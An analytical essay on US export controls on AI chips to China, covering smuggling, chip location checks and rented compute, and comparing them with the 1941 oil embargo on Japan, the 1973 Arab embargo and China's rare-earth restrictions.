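American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the best ones. TSMC prints the finest patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands, and uses machines from a few American and Japanese firms for other steps. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory.

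Few dangerous technologies have had as few suppliers as AI. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

### How American rules reach foreign factories

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, imposed restrictions in two parts. According to a later rule in the Federal Register, one part covered advanced chips, supercomputers and certain blacklisted companies, and the other covered chipmaking equipment. Sellers needed a licence, and BIS would presume that it should refuse one for the most sensitive sales to China. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese plants make advanced chips.

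A ban on shipments from the United States alone would have achieved little, because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods made abroad. The version for AI chips, as set out in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, applies when an item passes two tests:

1. The product test asks what the item is and how the manufacturer made it. A chip passes if it is powerful enough to be on the control list and the manufacturer used listed American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology.
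2. The destination test asks where the item is going and, in some versions, who owns the buyer.

Almost every advanced chip plant uses American machines, so TSMC needs an American licence to make a powerful AI chip for a Chinese customer even if no American company takes part. If it ignored the rule, it would risk fines and the loss of the machines and software it depends on. Secondary sanctions work in a similar way on banks, which risk losing access to dollars.

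The United States had already used the method against Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment. In 2020 it rewrote the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC earned about a seventh of its revenue from Huawei, but it stopped taking orders from Huawei and ended deliveries that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, mostly because it could no longer get chips for its phones.

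### Why Dutch and Japanese consent mattered

The October 2022 controls on equipment would do little to China if Dutch and Japanese companies kept selling it their machines, and American companies would lose business to them. The United States could have tried to bind ASML and Tokyo Electron through the foreign direct product rule, but that would have started a quarrel with the Netherlands and Japan, allies whose officials it needed to inspect shipments and stop engineers from servicing machines already in China.

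Under American pressure, the Netherlands had refused since 2019 to license exports of extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to wider controls. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, the previous generation, followed in September. Chinese chipmakers stocked up before the controls took effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 40% in 2024, partly because the Dutch rules still allowed many older models.

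China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, used the older machines to make chips as advanced as those the United States had meant the controls to block. It did this by printing each layer in several passes, and Huawei put the chips into a phone in August 2023. The method is slow and spoils more chips, which raises costs and limits output.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with suitable controls of their own. This threatened allied governments with US control over their companies' exports, while assuring them that they could keep control if they restricted those exports themselves. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory at the same time, including memory made in South Korea.

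### Tightening the limits, then selling to China

BIS had to decide how powerful a chip could be before exporting it required a licence. BIS's main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

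The 2022 limit covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing power but had connections just slow enough to be sold legally in China. BIS dropped the connection-speed threshold in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 to fall just under the new limit.

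| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since autumn 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, then under licence from that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
| B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

The Biden administration's last step was to limit chip sales to most of the world through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also controlled the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed AI models. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), the rule would have capped each country in a large middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, at about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. Chip companies and allied governments objected,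 and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

Policy towards China changed direction twice that year. In April the administration required a licence for the H20, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. After China restricted exports of rare earths that autumn, the two countries reached a truce. As part of it, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended a new rule that had extended its blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. The suspension lasts until 9 November 2026 unless extended.

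In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far better chip, if the government received 25%. The payment took the form of a tariff. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, sets the other terms. BIS considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must show that the sale would not delay American customers' orders, and can send China and Macau no more than half as many units as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

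Oddly, under the rule BIS reviewed applications case by case when a Chinese company wanted H200s for a data centre in China, but still presumed it would refuse when the company wanted the same chips for a subsidiary in Singapore.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also legally use the best chips by renting them in other countries. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore legally rent lawfully obtained Nvidia chips to a company in Beijing.

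ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's rented foreign computing power at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

BIS moved first against chips that Chinese companies bought for themselves abroad. BIS (2026) told exporters in guidance of 31 May 2026 that they needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China or with a parent there, wherever the chips were going. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) traces this requirement to November 2023. Many sellers had apparently assumed that it lapsed when the administration stopped enforcing the 2025 framework. BIS let data centres that already had such chips keep using them until further notice.

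The rule on renting followed in November and took effect on the 19th. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The limit covers linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites.
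- The requirement also applies when an operator already has the chips and later starts renting them to such customers.
- Operators that already provide this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, except for qualifying American-owned buyers.
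- Most of the 2025 framework, including the control on model weights, is formally gone. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips still applies to destinations worldwide.

A limit of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) equals about 760 H100s, which are rated at 15,800 TPP each, or roughly 330 of the newer B200s. A small business can still rent chips within that limit, but a company training a leading model needs tens of thousands of them.

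The commerce secretary chose the five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

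Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the department's move the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Press reports had linked Nvidia to $12 billion in deals with Megaspeed, a company that American officials were examining, and some chips from those deals may have reached China. Huang returned to the job on 23 November. On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). He said that Nvidia had followed the rules, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026).

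### How many chips smugglers moved

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun when the legal alternatives ran out. Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told a congressional committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of it before October 2023, when BIS banned the H800, but that large operations were under way by early 2024.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. An earlier study by CNAS (2025) put the figure for 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates the number smuggled through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a newer chip as more than one. Its median is 660,000, or about a third of all China's AI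 computing power.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, though countries' customs records also differ for lawful trade.

Chips are easy to divert because most pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. A dishonest buyer at any stage can send them on, usually through a third country and under another company's name. In the American tax campaign, a payer that failed to deduct the 30% from a foreign bank owed the money itself. A chip company risks much less because it keeps its revenue if a customer resells the chips without its knowledge. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that American officials found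 gaps in Nvidia's checks.

Prosecutors have brought a growing number of cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, and that it had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to an American server maker over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. Even so, prosecutions and press investigations together have exposed only a little over ten smuggling schemes.

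Established companies have received the largest fines, for goods other than AI chips. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei, and Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over chipmaking machines that reached SMIC. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising and could rise further under pending legislation, while the government's training and outreach for exporters have slowed.

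The maximum civil fine is generally twice the value of the sale, so a seller with a 30% profit margin would lose money on average only if its chance of paying the full fine were above 15%. About 300,000 of the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count left some trace in indictments or press reports, so detection may eventually be fairly good. But journalists did much of the detecting, often after the chips were in China, where American officials could not recover them.

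BIS has fewer than 600 staff to respond, and they also handle licences for every other controlled American product. In 2025 a single officer abroad covered all of Southeast Asia. The agency's budget that year was about $191 million, which Nvidia made in sales about every 13 hours. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026.

### Checking where chips are

If BIS could verify where chips were, it would not have to wait for a tip. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and automatic geolocation. By the report's standards, a good method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one kind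 of geolocation, based on timing signals, met all four standards.

In the timing method, a trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Hong Kong, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

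The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method did. They still found serious limitations in the timing method and recommend inspections as a supplement. A chip may reply slowly only because its connection is poor. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips are in the wrong country, and that the check flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 diverted chips and 990 that are where they should be, so only about half of the flagged chips would be violations.

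A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the network can't reply to a location check. Chips already sold may lack the necessary software, and a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. A chip can be in Malaysia, where its owner registered it, while a company in Beijing uses it for work that the November rule forbids. Location checks would make smuggling more expensive and give BIS more leads, but the agency would need enough staff to pursue them.

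### What the controls have done to China's computing power

The controls have left China with less computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted the site's cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity its computers could use. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales and estimated that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of that range.

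China is short of chips, not electricity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, and that Huawei's main chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. On those figures, Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, mainly because China can't buy the best lithography machines and probably won't make its own until after then. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented.

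Some of Huawei's chips also contained processor dies made abroad. TSMC made more than two million of them on orders from another company before it discovered the connection to Huawei in 2024 and stopped. BIS now presumes that an advanced chip is restricted unless an approved designer ordered it or the factory can show otherwise, and the November rule made that presumption harder to overcome.

The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Chinese companies that had preferred Nvidia had to order from Huawei and others, which gave those suppliers money and experience. In 2024 the Chinese government also set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. China had wanted to make its own chips since at least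 2015, but the controls probably made that goal more urgent.

Whether that matters depends on timing. Suppose China would need 12 years to build a full domestic supply if it could keep importing, and eight if it couldn't. The controls would then hold China back for eight years but leave it better supplied over the following four than it would have been without them. They would make sense for a government that thought the first eight years would be decisive, but not for one worried mainly about the years after.

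Chinese AI models have lagged much less than Chinese hardware. In the commentary *AI*, Parekh (2026) estimates that the American lead was three to six months until recently and is now stretching to nine. A developer can offset a shortage of chips by concentrating them on one model. A laboratory with 1.1 million H100-equivalents that uses a tenth of them to train one model is using 110,000. A rival with 81,000 could come fairly close by using them all to train one model, but it would have none left for experiments or customers. Chinese laboratories have also found cheaper training methods and had access to smuggled and rented chips.

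Chinese developers have also copied American models through distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

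Chip controls do little to stop distillation, because the copied material is text that the original developer sells to millions of customers. A company that copies a model this way still needs chips to train and run its own, but far fewer than the original developer used to find out what worked. So the controls have limited how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run more than they have limited those companies' ability to match a given American model some months later.

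### Controls on Russia since 2022

The United States and its partners used the same tools against Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within weeks, more than 30 governments had restricted sales of chips, aircraft parts and machine tools to Russia, a broader coalition than the one on AI chips. The United States also applied the foreign direct product rule to the whole country. It and its partners later agreed on a list of 50 types of goods that Russia needed most for its weapons.

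Russia's imports of controlled goods fell sharply and then recovered, mostly through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) that Russia's imports of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% lower than before the controls. But economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of controlled goods from China rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2023, and by 9% for others. Trade became harder again after December 2023, when the United States threatened to cut off the dollar accounts of foreign banks that handled payments for such goods.

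Export controls are far more promising for AI chips than they were for missile parts. A missile needs a few dozen chips, many of them ordinary parts mass-produced for cars and appliances, so a smuggler can supply a whole production run with a few boxes. AI developers need tens of thousands of expensive chips in one building that uses as much power as a town, so a leak of 5% hardly helps them. Even so, China got perhaps a third of its computing power from smugglers.

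### Delaying a rival and making it accept a limit

The United States has not used its controls to demand anything of China. In September 2022, when the Biden administration was preparing them, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. No official offered to lift the controls if China stopped training dangerous models or let inspectors into its data centres. China would lose the chips whether or not it accepted such limits, so *d* and *c* were equal. The controls could therefore reduce what China was able to build, but as a threat they gave it no reason to accept the limits.

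The US administration relaxed some of its controls on China in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue and as part of the truce over rare earths, rather than in exchange for restraint in AI. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that their control of rare earths, which the United States needed, had won them more relief than such restraint would have.

Chips could also serve as a reward. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that met international safety rules for AI could import the most advanced chips. Several draft AI treaties would also deny chips to states outside them. Suppose a government values access to foreign chips at 100 and freedom from the rules at 60. It should accept the rules. Once its own factories and smugglers can meet half its needs, access is worth only 50 and it should refuse. Denying a country chips for a long time without offering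 such a deal gives it time to develop these alternatives, which reduces the leverage that a later agreement would need.

A government that accepted such an agreement would also have to believe that the supply would continue. The United States stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, so a Chinese planner would have good reason to keep paying for domestic factories even if an agreement guaranteed supply. A government could also import chips for several years and then break the rules. Its suppliers could stop selling to it, but the chips it already had would keep working.

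## Embargoes on oil and rare earths

Oil has to be replaced as it is burned, unlike AI chips, which a country can use for years. Armies and factories need a constant supply of fuel and metals, so a state that withholds them can do serious damage within months. The amount of damage depends on how long the target's stocks last and how soon it can find another source.

### How long an embargo hurts

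Let *r* be the share of the target's normal supply that the embargo cuts off. This share depends on how much the target bought from the embargoing states and how much still arrives through third countries. Let *S* be the target's stock, measured in months of normal use, and *T* the number of months it needs to open new mines, find other suppliers or switch to a substitute. The stock can replace the lost supply for *S*/*r* months, and the shortage then lasts until month *T*.

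Suppose a country buys 80% of its supply of a metal from the country imposing the embargo, and traders in third countries replace a quarter of the lost imports. The gap is then 60% of normal supply. A stockpile equal to six months' normal use fills that gap for 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 months. If a new mine and refinery take three years, the shortage lasts from month 10 to month 36.

| Case | Supply missing | Stock (months of use) | Shortage begins (month) | New supply ready (month) | Months of shortage |
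|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 6 | 10 | 36 | 26 |
| No leakage | 80% | 6 | 7.5 | 36 | 28.5 |
| Leakage replaces half | 40% | 6 | 15 | 36 | 21 |
| Double the stock | 60% | 12 | 20 | 36 | 16 |
| New supply in half the time | 60% | 6 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Double the stock and half the time | 60% | 12 | 20 | 18 | 0 |

Rationing makes the stock last longer, as leakage does. In practice the dates are less exact, because companies start hoarding before the stock runs out and new supply arrives gradually.

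The target's government can make the same calculation. If it expects no substitute to arrive in time, it may seize a source of the material while it still has the fuel to fight.

### The oil embargo on Japan in 1941

Japan invaded China in 1937 and joined a military alliance with Germany and Italy in September 1940. The United States gradually stopped selling Japan aviation fuel, scrap iron, steel and copper, but kept selling it other oil. Japan imported about 90% of its oil, and 75% to 80% of those imports came from the United States, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). The only other convenient producer that could meet Japan's needs was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

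American officials had let oil exports to Japan continue because they feared that Japan would otherwise attack the Indies, as President Roosevelt told the Japanese ambassador on 24 July 1941 (Welles (1941), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State*). A State Department official wrote that year that other oil producers had also refused to join an embargo unless the United States promised to defend them (Bacon, in *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs*).

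By then Japan was moving troops into southern Indochina, a French colony from which it could attack both British Malaya and the Indies. Roosevelt offered to seek an agreement that would make Indochina neutral, like Switzerland, if Japan withdrew. Two days later he signed an order freezing Japanese assets in the United States. Japanese buyers now needed an export licence for each purchase and a permit to pay for it with their own dollars.

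Roosevelt seems to have wanted a restriction he could tighten gradually. He described the freeze on Japanese assets to a cabinet member as a noose around Japan's neck, which he would jerk now and then. United Press Association's *Embargo on Oil* reported that his order of 1 August banned exports of motor and aviation fuel but allowed other oil products up to pre-war quantities. In practice, officials at the State Department and the Treasury approved nothing. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and no oil left the United States or the Indies for Japan after 5 August, according to *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer* (Lehmann, 2009).

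Japan had about 54 million barrels of oil in stock, including 29 million for the navy, and used a little over 32 million a year, according to CIMSEC, an American maritime security organisation. It produced only about 3 million a year at home, so the stock could cover the shortfall for about 22 months, or less if Japan began a large new campaign.

American officials did not know these figures. warshipsresearch's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024) summarises a report by the US naval attaché in Tokyo, whose sources estimated Japan's total stocks at between 6 million and 10.8 million tons. One source estimated annual consumption at about 5.9 million tons. By these estimates, Japan might have run out of oil in the summer of 1942 or the summer of 1943.

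### Whether the embargo hastened the war

Japanese leaders paid close attention to when their oil would run out. The head of the planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, told an imperial conference in early September that stockpiles were the country's main problem, because its economy had developed through trade with the United States and Britain (Suzuki (1941), in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*). He expected liquid fuel to run out by the middle of 1942, even with strict limits on civilian use. Two months later, Prime Minister Hideki Tojo warned that the armed forces would have no petroleum in two years.

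An embargo of this kind weakens the target over time, which can lead it to attack early. Suppose a government values victory in a war at 100, defeat at zero and giving in to the sender's demands at 20. It thinks it has a 30% chance of winning now, but only a 10% chance a year from now, when it is short of fuel. War is therefore worth 30 today, which is better than giving in, but only 10 next year, which is worse. The government attacks now because it expects that the embargo would force it to give in if it waited.

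The historian Nicholas Mulder, whose book *The Economic Weapon* (2022) traces sanctions between the world wars, told the Hoover Institution that sanctions on the aggressive powers of the 1930s merely hastened their aggression. In Japan, he said, they settled the argument in favour of hardliners who wanted a self-sufficient empire. Japan had already begun to fear sanctions by the time the League of Nations imposed them on Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935, when it sent a secret mission to study how Italy resisted them, according to a CIA review of Mulder's book.

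Japan had also tried to make oil from coal, which would have shortened *T* without a war. Lehmann argues that the effort failed largely because the United States and Germany stopped supplying the equipment and expertise after 1939. Conquest was then the quickest remaining way to replace American oil.

The American demands made giving in look even worse. The United States wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and withdraw from Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared that the withdrawal might have to include Manchuria, which Japan had seized in 1931. Record argues that no great power would have accepted these terms. Accepting them would have left Japan dependent on American oil, with no assurance that Washington would not use the same threat to demand more.

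The United States and Britain had used oil more successfully against Spain in 1940, when they threatened its supply to keep it from entering the war. General Franco could comply without surrendering any territory. Mulder thinks this success encouraged American officials to expect the same from Japan.

The war had other causes besides the embargo. Japan had occupied southern Indochina before the freeze, and its chances of winning were falling anyway because the American navy was expanding so fast. Record himself calls Japanese aggression the root cause and thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. Continued oil sales would also have supplied Japan's war in China and added to its reserves. The embargo explains the timing of Japan's attack in December 1941 better than it explains the hostility between Japan and the United States.

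Historians also disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete cut-off:

- **Officials went further than he wanted.** US Naval Institute's *Bankrupting the Enemy*, by Edward Miller, blames Dean Acheson at the State Department for denying Japan the dollars to buy oil. Jonathan Utley and Irvine Anderson likewise stress the role of hawkish officials.
- **He intended it.** Lehmann thinks that Roosevelt hid a deliberate embargo behind paperwork to delay Japan's reaction while its reserves shrank and American defences grew. He points out that Roosevelt had existing oil licences revoked. Marc Trachtenberg also sees the policy as purposeful.
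- **He wanted to protect the Soviet Union.** Waldo Heinrichs argues that the embargo steered Japan south, away from joining Germany's invasion. Lehmann objects that Roosevelt acted only after Japan had already chosen to go south.
- **He could not back down.** Scott Sagan argues that, whatever the embargo's origin, Roosevelt feared public opinion if he lifted it.

Roosevelt learned in August that all oil shipments had stopped, and he let the ban stand. That makes it hard to believe the total ban was simply an accident, though it doesn't show that he had planned it in July. Either way, he gave up the gradual pressure he had described. With all American oil to Japan cut off, the United States had little left to threaten except war.

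On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect its advance into South-East Asia, and by March 1942 it had captured the Dutch East Indies. The oil wells there relieved Japan's shortage only briefly, because American submarines sank the tankers carrying the oil home, and fuel shortages were limiting Japanese operations as early as 1943. Withholding oil eventually weakened Japan's armed forces, but first it helped bring about a Pacific war that American commanders had wanted to avoid while they dealt with Germany.

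### Why rerouting blunted the 1973 embargo

Japan had nowhere else to buy because its three possible suppliers acted together and controlled the sea routes. The Arab oil producers did not have this kind of control over the United States' oil supply in 1973. After Egypt and Syria attacked Israel that October, the United States flew weapons to Israel. Saudi Arabia and other Arab states responded by banning oil sales to the United States and the Netherlands. They also cut their total output and promised further cuts until Israel withdrew from the land it had occupied in 1967.

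The ban on selling to named countries did little, because oil from other suppliers could be redirected to them. Suppose Arab producers sell 10 units of oil to the United States and 30 to Italy, while Iran sells 20 to Italy. If the Arab producers stop selling to the United States, Italy can buy those 10 units, and Iran can send 10 of its own to the United States. Every country still gets as much oil as before, although some tankers travel farther. International oil companies rerouted oil in this way on a large scale, and countries under the ban lost roughly the same proportion of their supply as other countries.

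The production cuts did far more harm, because rerouting could not replace oil that producers had not pumped. Arab output fell by about a quarter at the lowest point. Other producers made up a little of this, and the non-communist world lost less than a tenth of its supply. Even so, the official price of oil roughly quadrupled by January 1974. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 likewise kept oil from buyers regardless of their policies.

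The Arab oil producers won some diplomatic support in November 1973, when Japan and the European Community issued statements closer to the Arab position. Most of the producers lifted their oil embargo on the United States in March 1974. By then Israel had pulled back from the Suez Canal, but it still held most of the land it had taken in 1967.

Importing countries then tried to make another embargo less effective. They founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, and members that are net importers of oil must now hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. If a third of those imports stopped, such a stock would cover the loss for nine months. High oil prices also funded new fields in Alaska and the North Sea.

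### China's dispute with Japan in 2010

Rare earths are harder to reroute than oil because China dominates the supply. They are 17 metals, several of which are used in small, powerful magnets for car motors, wind turbines and missiles. Their ores are fairly common, but the metals are so alike chemically that separating them can take hundreds of steps. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

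In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near islands both countries claim. Two weeks later Japanese companies reported that rare-earth shipments from China had stopped. China denied imposing a ban, and researchers still dispute how complete the stoppage was. Japan released the captain within days, but China had also broken off high-level contacts and detained four Japanese citizens, so it is unclear how much the stoppage itself influenced Japan's decision. Shipments resumed in November.

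China had already cut its export quotas for all countries, and by mid-2011 some rare-earth prices had risen more than tenfold. The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged the quotas at the World Trade Organization and won in 2014. China dropped the quotas in 2015, more than four years after the dispute with Japan.

Japan began reducing its dependence on Chinese rare earths before the ruling. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz agreed to provide $250 million to Lynas, which mines rare earths in Australia and refines them in Malaysia. Manufacturers redesigned magnets to use less of the scarcest metals, and the government paid for recycling and stockpiles. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from around 90% to around 60% over roughly the next decade. Japan still depended almost completely on China for dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets working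 at high temperatures. Lynas did not produce separated dysprosium in Malaysia until May 2025.

Japan succeeded partly because it kept supporting Lynas when prices collapsed. The American company Molycorp, which had reopened a mine in California during the boom, went bankrupt in 2015. A dominant supplier can therefore lengthen *T* by selling cheaply after a crisis, since private investors won't finance a mine that loses money whenever trade returns to normal.

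### The controls of 2025

China restricted rare earth exports again on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most countries. It began requiring a licence to export seven of the metals, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets made with them. The requirement covered exports to every country, so an American company could not simply get the magnets through a German buyer.

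Most manufacturers held no more than a few months' stock of magnets. In May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and European parts makers shut several production lines. A $40,000 car can't leave the factory without magnets that cost a tiny fraction of that, so the losses were far greater than the value of the trade China gave up.

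The United States replied by restricting sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. In June China agreed to approve licences faster, and the United States lifted those restrictions. China reportedly limited many licences to six months, which made it harder for buyers to build up stocks.

At the end of September the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced much broader controls. It added five more rare earths to its list of controlled exports and claimed authority over goods made in other countries. From December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)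 reports that the controls also covered industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology.

The last rule closely resembled the American rule that lets Washington control chips made in Taiwan. Chinese officials would also have reviewed, case by case, rare earths for the most advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses, which would have given them a say over chipmaking. ASML's lithography machines contain rare-earth magnets, so China could have put pressure on the company at the centre of the Western chip controls.

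Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but he and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States did the same with its blacklist extension and its port fees on Chinese ships. The United States also cut one of its tariffs. China paused a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, optics and ammunition. It had imposed that ban in December 2024, a day after a round of American chip controls.

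Meanwhile, some antimony had got around China's export ban. Between December 2024 and April 2025 the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and much of the metal probably came from China.

### What happened when the truce fell due

Both governments extended the truce in November 2026, but only by two months. The United States went first, extending the suspension of its blacklist rule (DIGITIMES, *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule*, 2026). China extended its own suspensions on 9 November, a day before they were due to expire. After Trump and Xi met again later that month, China also extended the separate suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral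 export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026).

| Measure | Imposed by | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | China | In force |
| Wider rare-earth controls (October 2025) | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
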